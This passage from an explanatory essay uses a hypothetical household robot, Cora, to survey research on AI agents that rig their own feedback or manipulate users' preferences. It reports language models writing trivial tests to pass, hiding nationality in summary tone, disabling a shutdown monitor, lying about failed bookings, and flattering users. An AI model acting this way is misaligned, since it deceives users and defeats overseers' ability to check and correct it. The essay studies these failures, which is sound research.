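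If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer, and expects 5.2. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to ask the mother and expects 5.0. But the standard agent fetches the wrong thing whenever the parents disagree, which is half the time, so its true average is 2.45. If the parents always agree, both agents ask the father and get 5.2, since his answer is also hers.

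| What the robot knows | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's word | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, answer unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

These results illustrate the theory more than they test it. The grid is small enough to solve by hand, and the scores depend on assuming that the mother is right. If the default policy had been to ask the father, the standard agent's 5.2 in the third row would have been its true score. If the default had been to ask nobody, which interferes least with people, the agent would have learned nothing from them. Every environment would then get the even split, and the right action would be to take the money without asking, which was the standard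 agent's mistake in the second row.

### Tampering with feedback

Everitt and colleagues study the same problem as *feedback tampering*, in which an agent improperly influences the feedback that trains its reward function. In their example, a robot's reward function wrongly favours rocks over diamonds. Walking past its user would correct the reward function, but the robot can also step on a tile that changes it directly. An ordinary reward-maximising agent makes both rocks and diamonds count in its favour, then collects both. A counterfactual agent works out that a safe default policy of going to the user and staying there would have led to a reward function that favours diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

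An agent can tamper by asking a leading question, without breaking into anything. Everitt and Hutter imagine a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils and asks its supervisor a "suggestive question" to which the answer will almost certainly be "paperclips". They add that this wouldn't mislead a more intelligent system for interpreting answers.

They also compare three ways for an agent to treat answers it hasn't received yet. First, it can judge its plans only by what people have already told it. It then has no motive to influence later answers or to seek them, and it may commit a theft that it knows people will object to, because nobody has objected yet. Second, it can count the answers its plan would bring about, which gives it a reason to prefer plans that lead to convenient answers. Third, it can count the answers it would have received under a default policy, which lets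 it anticipate an objection without giving it a motive to prevent one.

Another of their proposals lets the agent follow a plan only if the plan isn't expected to change the estimated probability of any reward function. If Cora thinks there's a 40% chance that Prince wants tidying, she can't ask a question that she expects to raise that estimate to 80%. But if she can predict his answer perfectly, and the part of her that interprets answers can't, then every question will predictably change the estimate, so she can't ask anything. One way around this is to compare each plan with a default policy instead of the current estimate, but again somebody has to choose the default.

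### Cora with a default question

Prince answers "tidy" to Cora's leading question about the mess 80% of the time, and to her even-handed one 40% of the time. Suppose her designers make the leading question the default, so her goal is to do whichever job Prince would have named in reply to it. She still scores 10 for tidying, 4 for renovating and nothing for the wrong job. Suppose also that whenever he would say "tidy" to the even-handed question, he would say it to the leading one too.

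Tidying now has an 80% chance of being the right job whatever Cora asks, so she can't gain by steering him. Her options are worth:

- Tidying without asking: 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- Asking the leading question and doing what he says: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8.
- Asking the even-handed question: 8. If he says "tidy", she tidies and gets 10. If he says "renovate", there is still a two-thirds chance that he would have said "tidy" to the leading question, so she tidies anyway and expects 6.67. The average is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6.67 = 8.

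Cora can therefore ask Prince a fair question, get a plain answer, and then do the other job. If the leading question would annoy him by more than 0.8, she won't ask anything. The remedy has removed her incentive, as it should, but somebody chose the leading question as the default, although nothing in the formula favours it over the other, and that choice makes tidying twice as likely to count as what Prince wanted.

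This is still some progress. Designers can choose a default question before they know which job will be easier, and other people can inspect their choice, whereas Cora would choose her wording each time with her score in mind. The default is less reassuring if the designers have a stake in the answer, for example because their company sells storage boxes.

Another problem is that the remedy ignores what Prince learns from talking to Cora. Suppose the default policy is to ask one question and say nothing else, but Cora also warns Prince about the smell of his paint, and he picks another. Under the default policy, he would never have heard about the smell and would have kept his first choice, so Cora has reason to buy the smelly paint. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update from its user if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy.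 The designers could add the warning to the default policy, but they would need to foresee everything worth telling Prince. Everitt and Hutter note that such an agent can't ask for a particular piece of information and have the answer count unless the default policy would also have obtained it.

Cora also needs to predict a conversation that never took place. Everitt and colleagues see an advantage in this approach over treating Prince's answers as evidence of a hidden preference, because designers don't have to specify how answers relate to preferences. The agent can learn how people respond, provided they respond the same way in real and imagined cases. That is plausible for one question on Cora's first morning. It is less plausible after a year together, because she would have to imagine a Prince who had spent that year with a different Cora.

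### Giving no credit for changed opinions

A related approach leaves the agent free to respond to Prince as he is now, but gives it no credit for results that it reaches by changing him. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from parts of the world that they call "delicate", such as a user's political opinions. It's hard to write a reward function for these, and deliberate influence over them can easily do harm. Their agent rates each action a by

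E[ U(a, Z_ā) ]

where U is the total reward, Z is the delicate variable, and Z_ā is how that variable would have developed if the agent had taken a default action ā instead. An action can earn credit through everything else it affects, but a change in Z adds nothing to its score.

They illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the robot could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, though, it takes the short way, because the objective removes the motive for pushing without requiring the robot to act as though the path were blocked.

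Suppose Prince's taste is the delicate variable. If showing him pictures of bare rooms would make him want an easier job, Cora gets no credit for the saving. But if he comes to like bare rooms on his own, she can work with his new taste. Likewise, if he changes his mind about the paint, she takes his new choice as given, provided the comparison restarts from his current views at each decision. She may have no reason to tell him about the paint's smell, though. If the designers protect his beliefs as well as his tastes, the benefit of informing him also passes through a protected variable, so she gets no credit for it.

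Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. This suggests that cutting the path through Prince's taste is enough to remove any intent to change it, though the agent may still change it as a side effect.

Side effects can be large. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender system whose users clicked on articles that interested them and grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But the drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some. An accurate recommender keeps showing people topics they already like, which in this simulation was enough to increase their interest in those topics.

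Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the protected variable is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political opinions might be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. Prince has never had an opinion on how to arrange his books, so any opinion he forms probably won't be stable. The approach therefore protects preferences less well when they are unsettled, which is when a clarifying question is most useful.

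In practice, when more than one time step is involved, experiments alone generally can't measure how much of an effect travels along a particular path. Designers also need a simulation or further assumptions, and it is hard to simulate Prince well enough to tell what he would have come to like without Cora.

### A test on language models

Cora's designers could avoid some of this modelling by giving her choice of question no credit for how the job turns out. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes training language models in roughly this way. The method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful it looks to an overseer, and ignores the rewards that later steps earn.

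One of their tasks resembles asking a clarifying question, because the model helps to set the standard for its own work. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. An automated judge checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its training score was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the model had nothing to gain from writing easy tests, and it wrote better code despite a lower training score.

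A second task shows that the problem can easily return. The model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers tried judging each summary by how well a frozen model made the decision from it. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. This suggests that an overseer should judge whether Cora's question looks fair before she asks it, without simulating how Prince will respond and how well the job will then go.

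This would remove Cora's incentive to choose the leading question to get an easier job. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, and that the method can't stop a single bad action that scores well by itself. If Prince is the overseer, the question that earns Cora the most approval may be the most flattering one.

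### The conflict with correction

This is awkward for a corrigible agent because, as Armstrong and colleagues warn, letting people modify the learning process almost certainly makes it riggable. Suppose Prince finds out that Cora's default is the leading question and tells her to make the even-handed one her default instead. By her present goal, that would be a mistake. If she did what he said in reply to the even-handed question, she would expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8, compared with 8.8 for asking the leading one. So she has a reason to talk him out of the change. Her designers could require her to accept it, but then her goal would depend on what the real Prince tells her to change. She can influence that, so the process would be riggable again.

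Everitt and colleagues propose giving an uninfluenceable learning process to an agent that plans as if nobody will ever change that process. The agent won't resist a change, because its plans never take one into account. If the process causes trouble, the user can replace it with one that keeps the current reward function, then correct that function directly. But the agent has no reason to protect the process from accidents. Everitt and Hutter warn that agents that ignore future changes in this way may also build helpers that resist correction.

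Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, approaches the conflict from the other side, starting with an agent that has some goal and making it accept changes to that goal. Forbidding it to refuse changes gives it a reason to stop people requesting them, while rewarding it for each change gives it a reason to provoke them. Hudson instead allows the agent to refuse at no cost, scores every action as if it had refused, and adds a small bonus, δ, for choosing to accept:

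reward = (expected score under the original goal if it refuses) + δ if it accepts

The agent now gains nothing by going out of its way to prevent a request, because its score is already calculated as if the request would have had no effect. Accepting a request is always better by δ. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, scoring the agent this way does not reduce its performance before somebody requests a change.

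Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time, but only 1% of the time with the transformed goal. They still cheated about 92% of the time, as expected, because the transformation makes an agent accept correction but doesn't improve its original goal.

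For the same reason, it doesn't determine how Cora should ask. If her goal is to score well by whatever Prince says he meant, getting his answer is part of pursuing that goal, and she still prefers the leading question. If his answer counts as a change to her goal, she has to score each question as if she were going to ignore the reply. The wording then makes no difference to her, but asking still annoys Prince somewhat and brings her no benefit, so she won't ask at all.

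## Judging influence when preferences really change

Uninfluenceable learning and counterfactual questions both base the right answer on something Cora can't influence, such as an intention Prince already had or the reply he would have given to a default question. But Prince may come to want something only because she brought it up. His preferences before and after the conversation are then both sincere, and somebody has to decide which ones count. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model to compare ways of deciding this.

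### A model in which the judge changes

To the standard model, with its single reward function, Carroll and colleagues add Θ, the set of cognitive states, or conditions, that the person can be in. The rule for what happens next becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Each condition also has its own reward function, R_θ.

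Every R_θ scores every possible step, including steps at which the person is in a condition other than θ. For example, a sober man may want his friends to keep his car keys at midnight, even though he knows he will be drunk by then and want them back.

A task is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. If Prince would want the hallway clear however his preferences changed, the task isn't normatively ambiguous, and Cora can clear it. But if his instructions would depend on how his preferences changed, someone has to decide which of those preferences Cora should follow.

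Carroll and colleagues argue that designers can't avoid the problem by treating Prince's tastes as part of the state of the world and writing a single reward function that takes them into account. If the function scores each moment by the tastes Prince has at that moment, the designers have already picked one of the possible answers, and it has serious problems. If the function could work some other way, they still have to choose how.

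### When pushing pays

In the main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his old self. The two Bobs score each step as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

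The task is normatively ambiguous because the old Bob wants never to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob wants to keep seeing it, even if he stops being one.

Suppose the agent scores each step by the opinion Bob holds at that step. Leaving him alone scores 10 per step. The first push scores −100, because Bob still holds his original opinion, and each later push scores 100. Over H steps, leaving him alone totals 10H and pushing at every step totals 100H − 200.

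| Steps planned | Leave him alone | Push every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

An agent that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does better by pushing. At the end, Bob will truthfully say that he is delighted with the service.

A defender of this way of scoring could accept the result and argue that, if the numbers are right, converting Bob makes his life go better by his own standards, apart from one bad step. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can add up scores over time and compare the old Bob's scores with the converted Bob's, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. Setting the old Bob's score for conversion far below −100, on the grounds that he would truly dread it, doesn't help either, because the converted Bob could raise his own scores to match, and the two could keep adjusting their scores indefinitely.

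They also give a case in which this way of scoring makes the agent act against the preferences of both the original and the influenced person. Suppose a person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and would score them at 25 and 20 once influenced. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing the person and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. The agent therefore influences the person, because the influenced version scores both options higher.

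Carroll and colleagues then use all of Bob's numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged while she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the nudges, including the ones she gets when tired. Many people who object to converting Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana, yet the two cases are mathematically identical. Any general rule based only on the scores and how they change must therefore give the same result for both.

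### The reluctant poet

Going by what the person wanted at the start can still give an agent a reason to change their mind, though it seems safer because the agent ignores all later changes. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will be averse to it.

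By Derek's original preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. Doing so changes his preferences, and by his new preferences every step scores −10. This happens only because the life he asked for happens to turn him into someone who dislikes it. Cora could do the same to Prince by giving him the bare white living room he has always wanted, if living with it would make him hate it.

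Using initial preferences can also stop a person from changing. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the agent first learned what he wanted, its best policy would be to keep him one, and to convert him back if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the agent from time to time may not help, because Bob would still say he wants more conspiracy theories.

One of their examples uses *Overcooked*, a video game about running a kitchen. They imagine a player who starts out caring only about serving dishes but enjoys any job more each time he does it. Two kinds of agent would each keep him from finding out for himself what he likes. An agent that serves his initial preferences would stop him from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when doing so would help the score, because he might come to enjoy it. An agent that serves his preferences at each moment would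 block his way to the plates until he started handling onions. Each dish needs three onions and only one plate, so he would have more to enjoy if he liked handling onions.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues' test for influence, a departure from the inaction baseline, can now be written out. With π_noop for the policy of always doing nothing, a policy π influences the person when

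P(path of θ | π) ≠ P(path of θ | π_noop)

where the path of θ is the whole series of conditions the person goes through. The comparison allows for the fact that people change anyway. If Prince was going to tire of his curtains by spring, Cora isn't influencing him by being there when it happens.

The definition depends on what counts as doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues admit can be hard to define. For a news recommender, they count ordinary news as inaction and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. Inaction is no easier to define for Cora. If she ignores "make the house look nice", Prince might tidy up himself, give up on the idea, or call a decorator who sells him a new kitchen. What counts as her influence depends on which of these would have happened.

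### Why changing the planning horizon doesn't solve it

Designers could keep agents short-sighted, since Bob is safe from an agent that plans only two steps ahead, but this only prevents influence that lowers reward now and raises it later. A short-sighted agent will still use influence that is rewarded immediately. For example, clickbait gets an immediate click but makes the reader trust the site less afterwards. An agent that plans one step ahead serves it, while one that plans further ahead can take the lost trust into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

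Longer horizons also carry risks. An agent can't learn a ten-step plan for making someone dependent on it if its training covers only two steps, so extending the training to ten makes new kinds of influence possible. It also gives the agent more time to make up any points it loses while changing someone. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about this for simple tasks in which the person can change only once and can't change back. If the long-run average score per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, then for a long enough horizon every best policy under real-time scoring changes the person. This holds however many points the agent loses in making the change, because it loses them only once and the higher average continues indefinitely.

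The safe horizons needn't form a single range either. In another of their examples, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the better policy only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested the agent at 5 and 20 steps would find nothing wrong.

It can even be hard to tell how short-sighted a system is. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but if it picks the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and its makers keep retraining it on the results, it can gradually learn the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

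### Eight objectives

Perhaps a better objective can fix the problem if the horizon can't. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, r(θ, t) is the score that the person in condition θ gives to what happens at step t. The person's condition is θ_0 at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end. P₀ is a probability under inaction, and EU_θ is the expected total score according to R_θ. Where the table gives a sum, the agent maximises its expected value.

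| Objective | Formula or rule | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ_t r(θ_t, t) | The person living through each moment judges it | Pays the agent to turn people into easier judges |
| Final reward | Σ_t r(θ_H, t) | People often judge better in hindsight | Only the last judge matters, and the agent can choose who that is |
| Initial reward | Σ_t r(θ_0, t) | Later changes of mind earn the agent nothing | Locks people in, or changes them as a side effect |
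| Natural-shift reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P₀(θ_t = θ) · r(θ, t) | Allows for changes that would have happened anyway | Still pushes Derek into poetry, and gives up on helping people develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ_t r(θ_t, t), using only policies that leave the path of θ as it would be under inaction | Rules out influence altogether | Often leaves nothing the agent may do |
| Myopic reward | r(θ_t, t) for the current step only | The agent can't plan to profit from a later change | Allows influence that pays at once, and makes the agent less capable |
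| Privileged reward | Σ_t r(θ*, t) for one chosen condition θ* | Good if the designers choose the right judge | They have to know which one is right, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
| Pareto rule | EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ the person could reach, with no other such policy better for one θ and worse for none | No possible self loses by the agent's existence | Inaction may be the only policy that passes |

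Final reward gives the agent the most freedom to manipulate. Under it, the agent converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead, because Bob, once converted, assigns a reward of 100 to the action that converted him. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this objective, because raters judge each reply after it has influenced them. The same training also looks myopic if each reply counts as a complete step.

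Natural-shift reward is related to the path-specific objectives that give an agent no credit for results it reaches through a protected variable. It protects Bob, who would have stayed as he was without the agent, but it doesn't protect Derek. Without the agent, Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry, so the agent judges his life as a poet by the standards he would have had if he had never lived it.

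Privileged reward includes some ambitious ideas about what AI should aim for, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Because nobody can be put into that condition and asked, designers would have to guess the reward function people would have in it, and any disagreement about what Prince should want would become a disagreement about that guess.

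Carroll and colleagues propose the Pareto rule, which permits influence when every possible self prefers the result to inaction. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's possible selves disagree about which career is better, but they all agree that staying undecided is worst. The agent may therefore encourage either career, though the rule doesn't help it choose between them.

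For Bob, only inaction passes, and Carroll and colleagues expect the same in many other settings. The rule also has an odd consequence, because it covers every condition the agent could bring about, however perverse. If Cora could talk Prince into loving squalor, she would need the consent of that version of Prince before she tidied. As she became more persuasive, she would have to satisfy more versions of him and could do less. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule becomes trivial without some standard for judging changes of preference. Such a standard could at least exclude a version of Prince that exists only because someone talked him into nonsense.

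### A question about a wall

Suppose that Cora, on hearing "make the house look nice", asks, "Have you ever thought of taking out that wall?" Prince hasn't. He shrugs and lets her make a start, and within a month he wants an open-plan ground floor. She could have tidied instead and never mentioned the wall. She has to commit to one course for three months, and the two Princes would give these scores per month:

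| | Prince as he was | Prince once he has come round |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy | 5 | 2 |
| Ask about the wall and renovate | −3 | 10 |

Tidying leaves Prince's preferences unchanged and earns 15 under real-time reward. Renovating earns −3 in the first month, while he is still doubtful, and 10 in each of the next two, for a total of 17, so Cora asks about the wall. If she planned only two months ahead, she would tidy, because renovating would earn 7 and tidying 10. Under final reward, renovating is worth 30, because the converted Prince values the first month at 10 as well.

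The next table shows what each objective recommends for Prince, alongside its recommendations for Bob and Derek as they are at the start.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Prince |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | Renovate |
| Final | Convert him | Push him into poetry | Renovate |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Tidy |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Tidy |
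| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Tidy, if a tidy house doesn't change him |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Tidy |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen judge | Depends on the chosen judge | Depends on the chosen judge |
| Pareto rule | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Tidy |

Under final reward, the assistant pushes Derek to write until the last step and then lets him stop, so that he is ambitious again when he judges the whole process.

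The Pareto rule does well here partly because the old Prince dislikes the renovation. If he scored it at 1 a month instead of −3, both Princes would prefer the renovation to nothing, and the rule would allow it. The old Prince would still much prefer tidying, at 15 against 3, but the rule would let Cora talk him out of it. The rule only requires her to do better than no agent at all, which is a weak requirement for someone who has just been given an instruction.

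Five of the objectives have Cora tidy and keep quiet about the wall. That may not be good service, since Prince asked for a nice house and might be glad to learn what is possible. Suppose Cora tells him that the wall isn't load-bearing and that the back room would get sun until evening. Or suppose she leaves pictures of the neighbours' extensions on his breakfast table every day until he feels ashamed of his house. Prince could end up with the same preferences and give the same scores in both cases. As with Bob and Diana, one would have to look at how his preferences changed, which the scores don't record.

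### What philosophers make of changing selves

Carroll and colleagues trace these difficulties to an older debate about how a person should make choices that will change what they care about. Parfit considered whether people could judge their lives timelessly, as wholes, and concluded that they can't in practice, because everyone judges from some particular time. Likewise, if Cora asks Prince which of his opinions should count, his answer will reflect what he cares about when she asks.

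Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that some decisions are too big to make rationally, because they replace the values a person would use to make them. L. A. Paul likewise argued that there is no rational basis for choices that transform the self. Taking out a wall is a much smaller choice than the ones they discuss, but it has the same structure. On their view, Cora would be mistaken to expect a formula for deciding which Prince is right.

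Richard Pettigrew is more hopeful, and proposes that people choose by taking a weighted average of what their different selves value. Applied to Prince's three months, with weight w on his old self, tidying is worth 15w + 6(1 − w) and renovating is worth −9w + 30(1 − w). The two are equal when w is ½, so Cora should tidy if the old Prince gets more than half the weight and renovate if he gets less. This clarifies what people disagree about, but someone still has to pick the weight. Paul was not convinced by Pettigrew's theory. Carroll and colleagues think it is a significant step forward, but they worry that people who reconsider their weights at every decision will make inconsistent plans.

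Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges themselves better off. The renovation passes this test easily, but so does Bob's conversion, which is a good reason to distrust the test. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can cause the person to approve of it, and suggested requiring their approval both before and after the nudge. The Pareto rule extends his idea from single nudges to whole policies.

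Pettigrew's version is less strict than it sounds, because he lets people give some weight to their other selves when they judge. The old Prince could think, "I don't want this now, but I expect I'll love it, and that matters to me." Cora could then proceed honestly by telling him that people who start talking about walls often end up wanting them gone, and asking whether he would like to have that conversation. This doesn't fully avoid influencing him, since her prediction may itself make removing the walls attractive.

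Kanwal and Tran would look at how preferences develop over time instead of choosing one of Prince's selves as the judge. They want changes that are coherent, that the person endorses on reflection, and that rest on good evidence rather than manipulation. They point out that society already shapes preferences on purpose, for instance through moral education and helping people stop smoking. Designers could use this approach to distinguish the sunlight from the breakfast-table pictures, which they can't do with any of the eight formulas from the scores alone, but they would have to define manipulation.

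### What training on approval has produced

The theory predicts that an agent trained on people's reactions will learn to change those reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using language models that are now old and small. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on conversations that simulated users had rated up or down. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

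In the experiment nearest to Prince's case, undecided users asked the chatbot whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Williams and colleagues arranged for users who went ahead to enjoy it at first, which raised their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

In another experiment, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it kept asking for more details as though nothing had happened, or asked a question such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" These look like ordinary clarifying questions, but a user who decided to stay at home would never discover the failed booking, and the chatbot would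 not have to admit it.

The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot lied less about the bookings but more often talked users out of travelling, which is harder to catch. Mixing in ordinary safety training data didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the total. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded bad advice, the chatbot learned to recognise them and treated everybody else well. It often passed standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

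All of this happened in conversations of one or two turns, which supports the view that short horizons aren't enough. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm, so the experiments provide little evidence about long-term influence. They do show that training can produce a model that finds such easily led people if they exist, but not how many real people are like this, because the researchers wrote the vulnerable users themselves.

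In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, partly because users in a small trial liked it. That trial had the same weakness as final reward, because it relied on the judgement of people the model had already been flattering.

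OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. *Position* (2026) also treats flattery as a predictable result of optimising for short-term approval. It describes reports of users who were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing while the assistant kept affirming an account increasingly detached from reality. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people come to regret, but it would not have helped Bob, whose satisfaction is permanent.

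El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. Although the models were told to stay truthful, harmful content became more common in nine of ten pairings of a model with a type of harm. The exception was disinformation in one model's posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Most of the changes were small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in the same model's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, for example, while disinformation in the other model's posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Real people who were shown pairs of product descriptions chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training also worked on humans, though only slightly better than chance.

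Companies optimise for people's reactions on a large scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, refined to make users talk to it more. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long trials. Meta went too far with version 12, when the model it used to predict users' preferences favoured the new version's replies more than 70% of the time, yet engagement fell. Afterwards it kept that figure below 65%. This limit protects the company from optimising for faulty predictions, but it doesn't protect users when the predictions are accurate, and the reported measures don't show whether the conversations changed what anybody wanted.

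One of their findings is relevant to Cora. Users tended not to give a thumbs-up to clarifying replies early in a conversation, so the models that predicted thumbs-up favoured long answers over clarifying questions. An agent trained on Prince's approval might therefore never ask him anything, even about the wall, and start work on whichever reading of "nice" he was most likely to approve of.

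## What questions, options and suggested interpretations do to people

If Cora does ask, her question might affect Prince's answer, how carefully he checks the work that follows, what he does next, or what he still wants a month later. Experimenters usually measure only one of these and seldom the last, so even a large effect on people's answers may not show whether their preferences changed.

### Checking less after a clarifying question

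Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use a chat assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. Half got an answer straight away, while the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

The researchers had prepared the answers in advance. Every decision had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with a preference that the instructions left open. For example, somebody had to install the lock within a week, but participants could decide whether to do it themselves. Each person saw one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one of them. Even the faulty answers followed the person's stated preferences, so an answer might respect somebody's wish to install the lock himself but have it arrive in two weeks.

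| | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | Yes |
| Answers for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Confidence in using a faulty answer (out of 100) | 56.8 | 63.1 | No |
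| Faults that people named in a written request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Faults that people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | No |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |

People accepted correct answers 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones when there were no questions, and 24 points more often when there were. So the questions made people more willing to accept any answer, correct or faulty, but hardly changed how well they told the two apart.

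Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. When the assistant didn't ask about people's preferences, it picked them at random, so its answers suited people better when it did ask. Requests for changes on grounds of taste fell from 19% to 11%. The better fit doesn't justify the missed faults, which concerned requirements that stayed on the screen throughout.

People who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had touched on, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They named 23% of the faults in the parts that questions had touched on and 37% of the faults elsewhere. Both differences were significant. The shares of faults they later said they had noticed (37% and 43%) did not differ significantly.

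Suppose Prince tells Cora that guests are coming on Friday. She asks whether he'd like matt or gloss paint, he says matt, and she comes back with a plan for matt paint that will be dry on Sunday. These results suggest that he is more likely to miss the problem with the date because they have just talked about the paint. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such an exchange makes people feel that the matter is settled. But the assistant had also tailored the parts it asked about to people's answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of getting what one asked for.

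The study measured scrutiny and acceptance, so it doesn't show that the questions changed what anyone wanted. The decisions were also imaginary, and people might check more carefully if they had to live with the lock. The result still matters for a corrigible agent, which depends on its principal to catch its mistakes. Trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the two groups, so a designer who surveyed users only about trust could easily miss the change in how they checked its work.

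### Whether asking about an act makes people do it

Asking people about something they might do can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. In an example from *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015), researchers asked students about their intentions to exercise. Two months later, 26% of them reported exercising, compared with 14% of students who hadn't answered the question.

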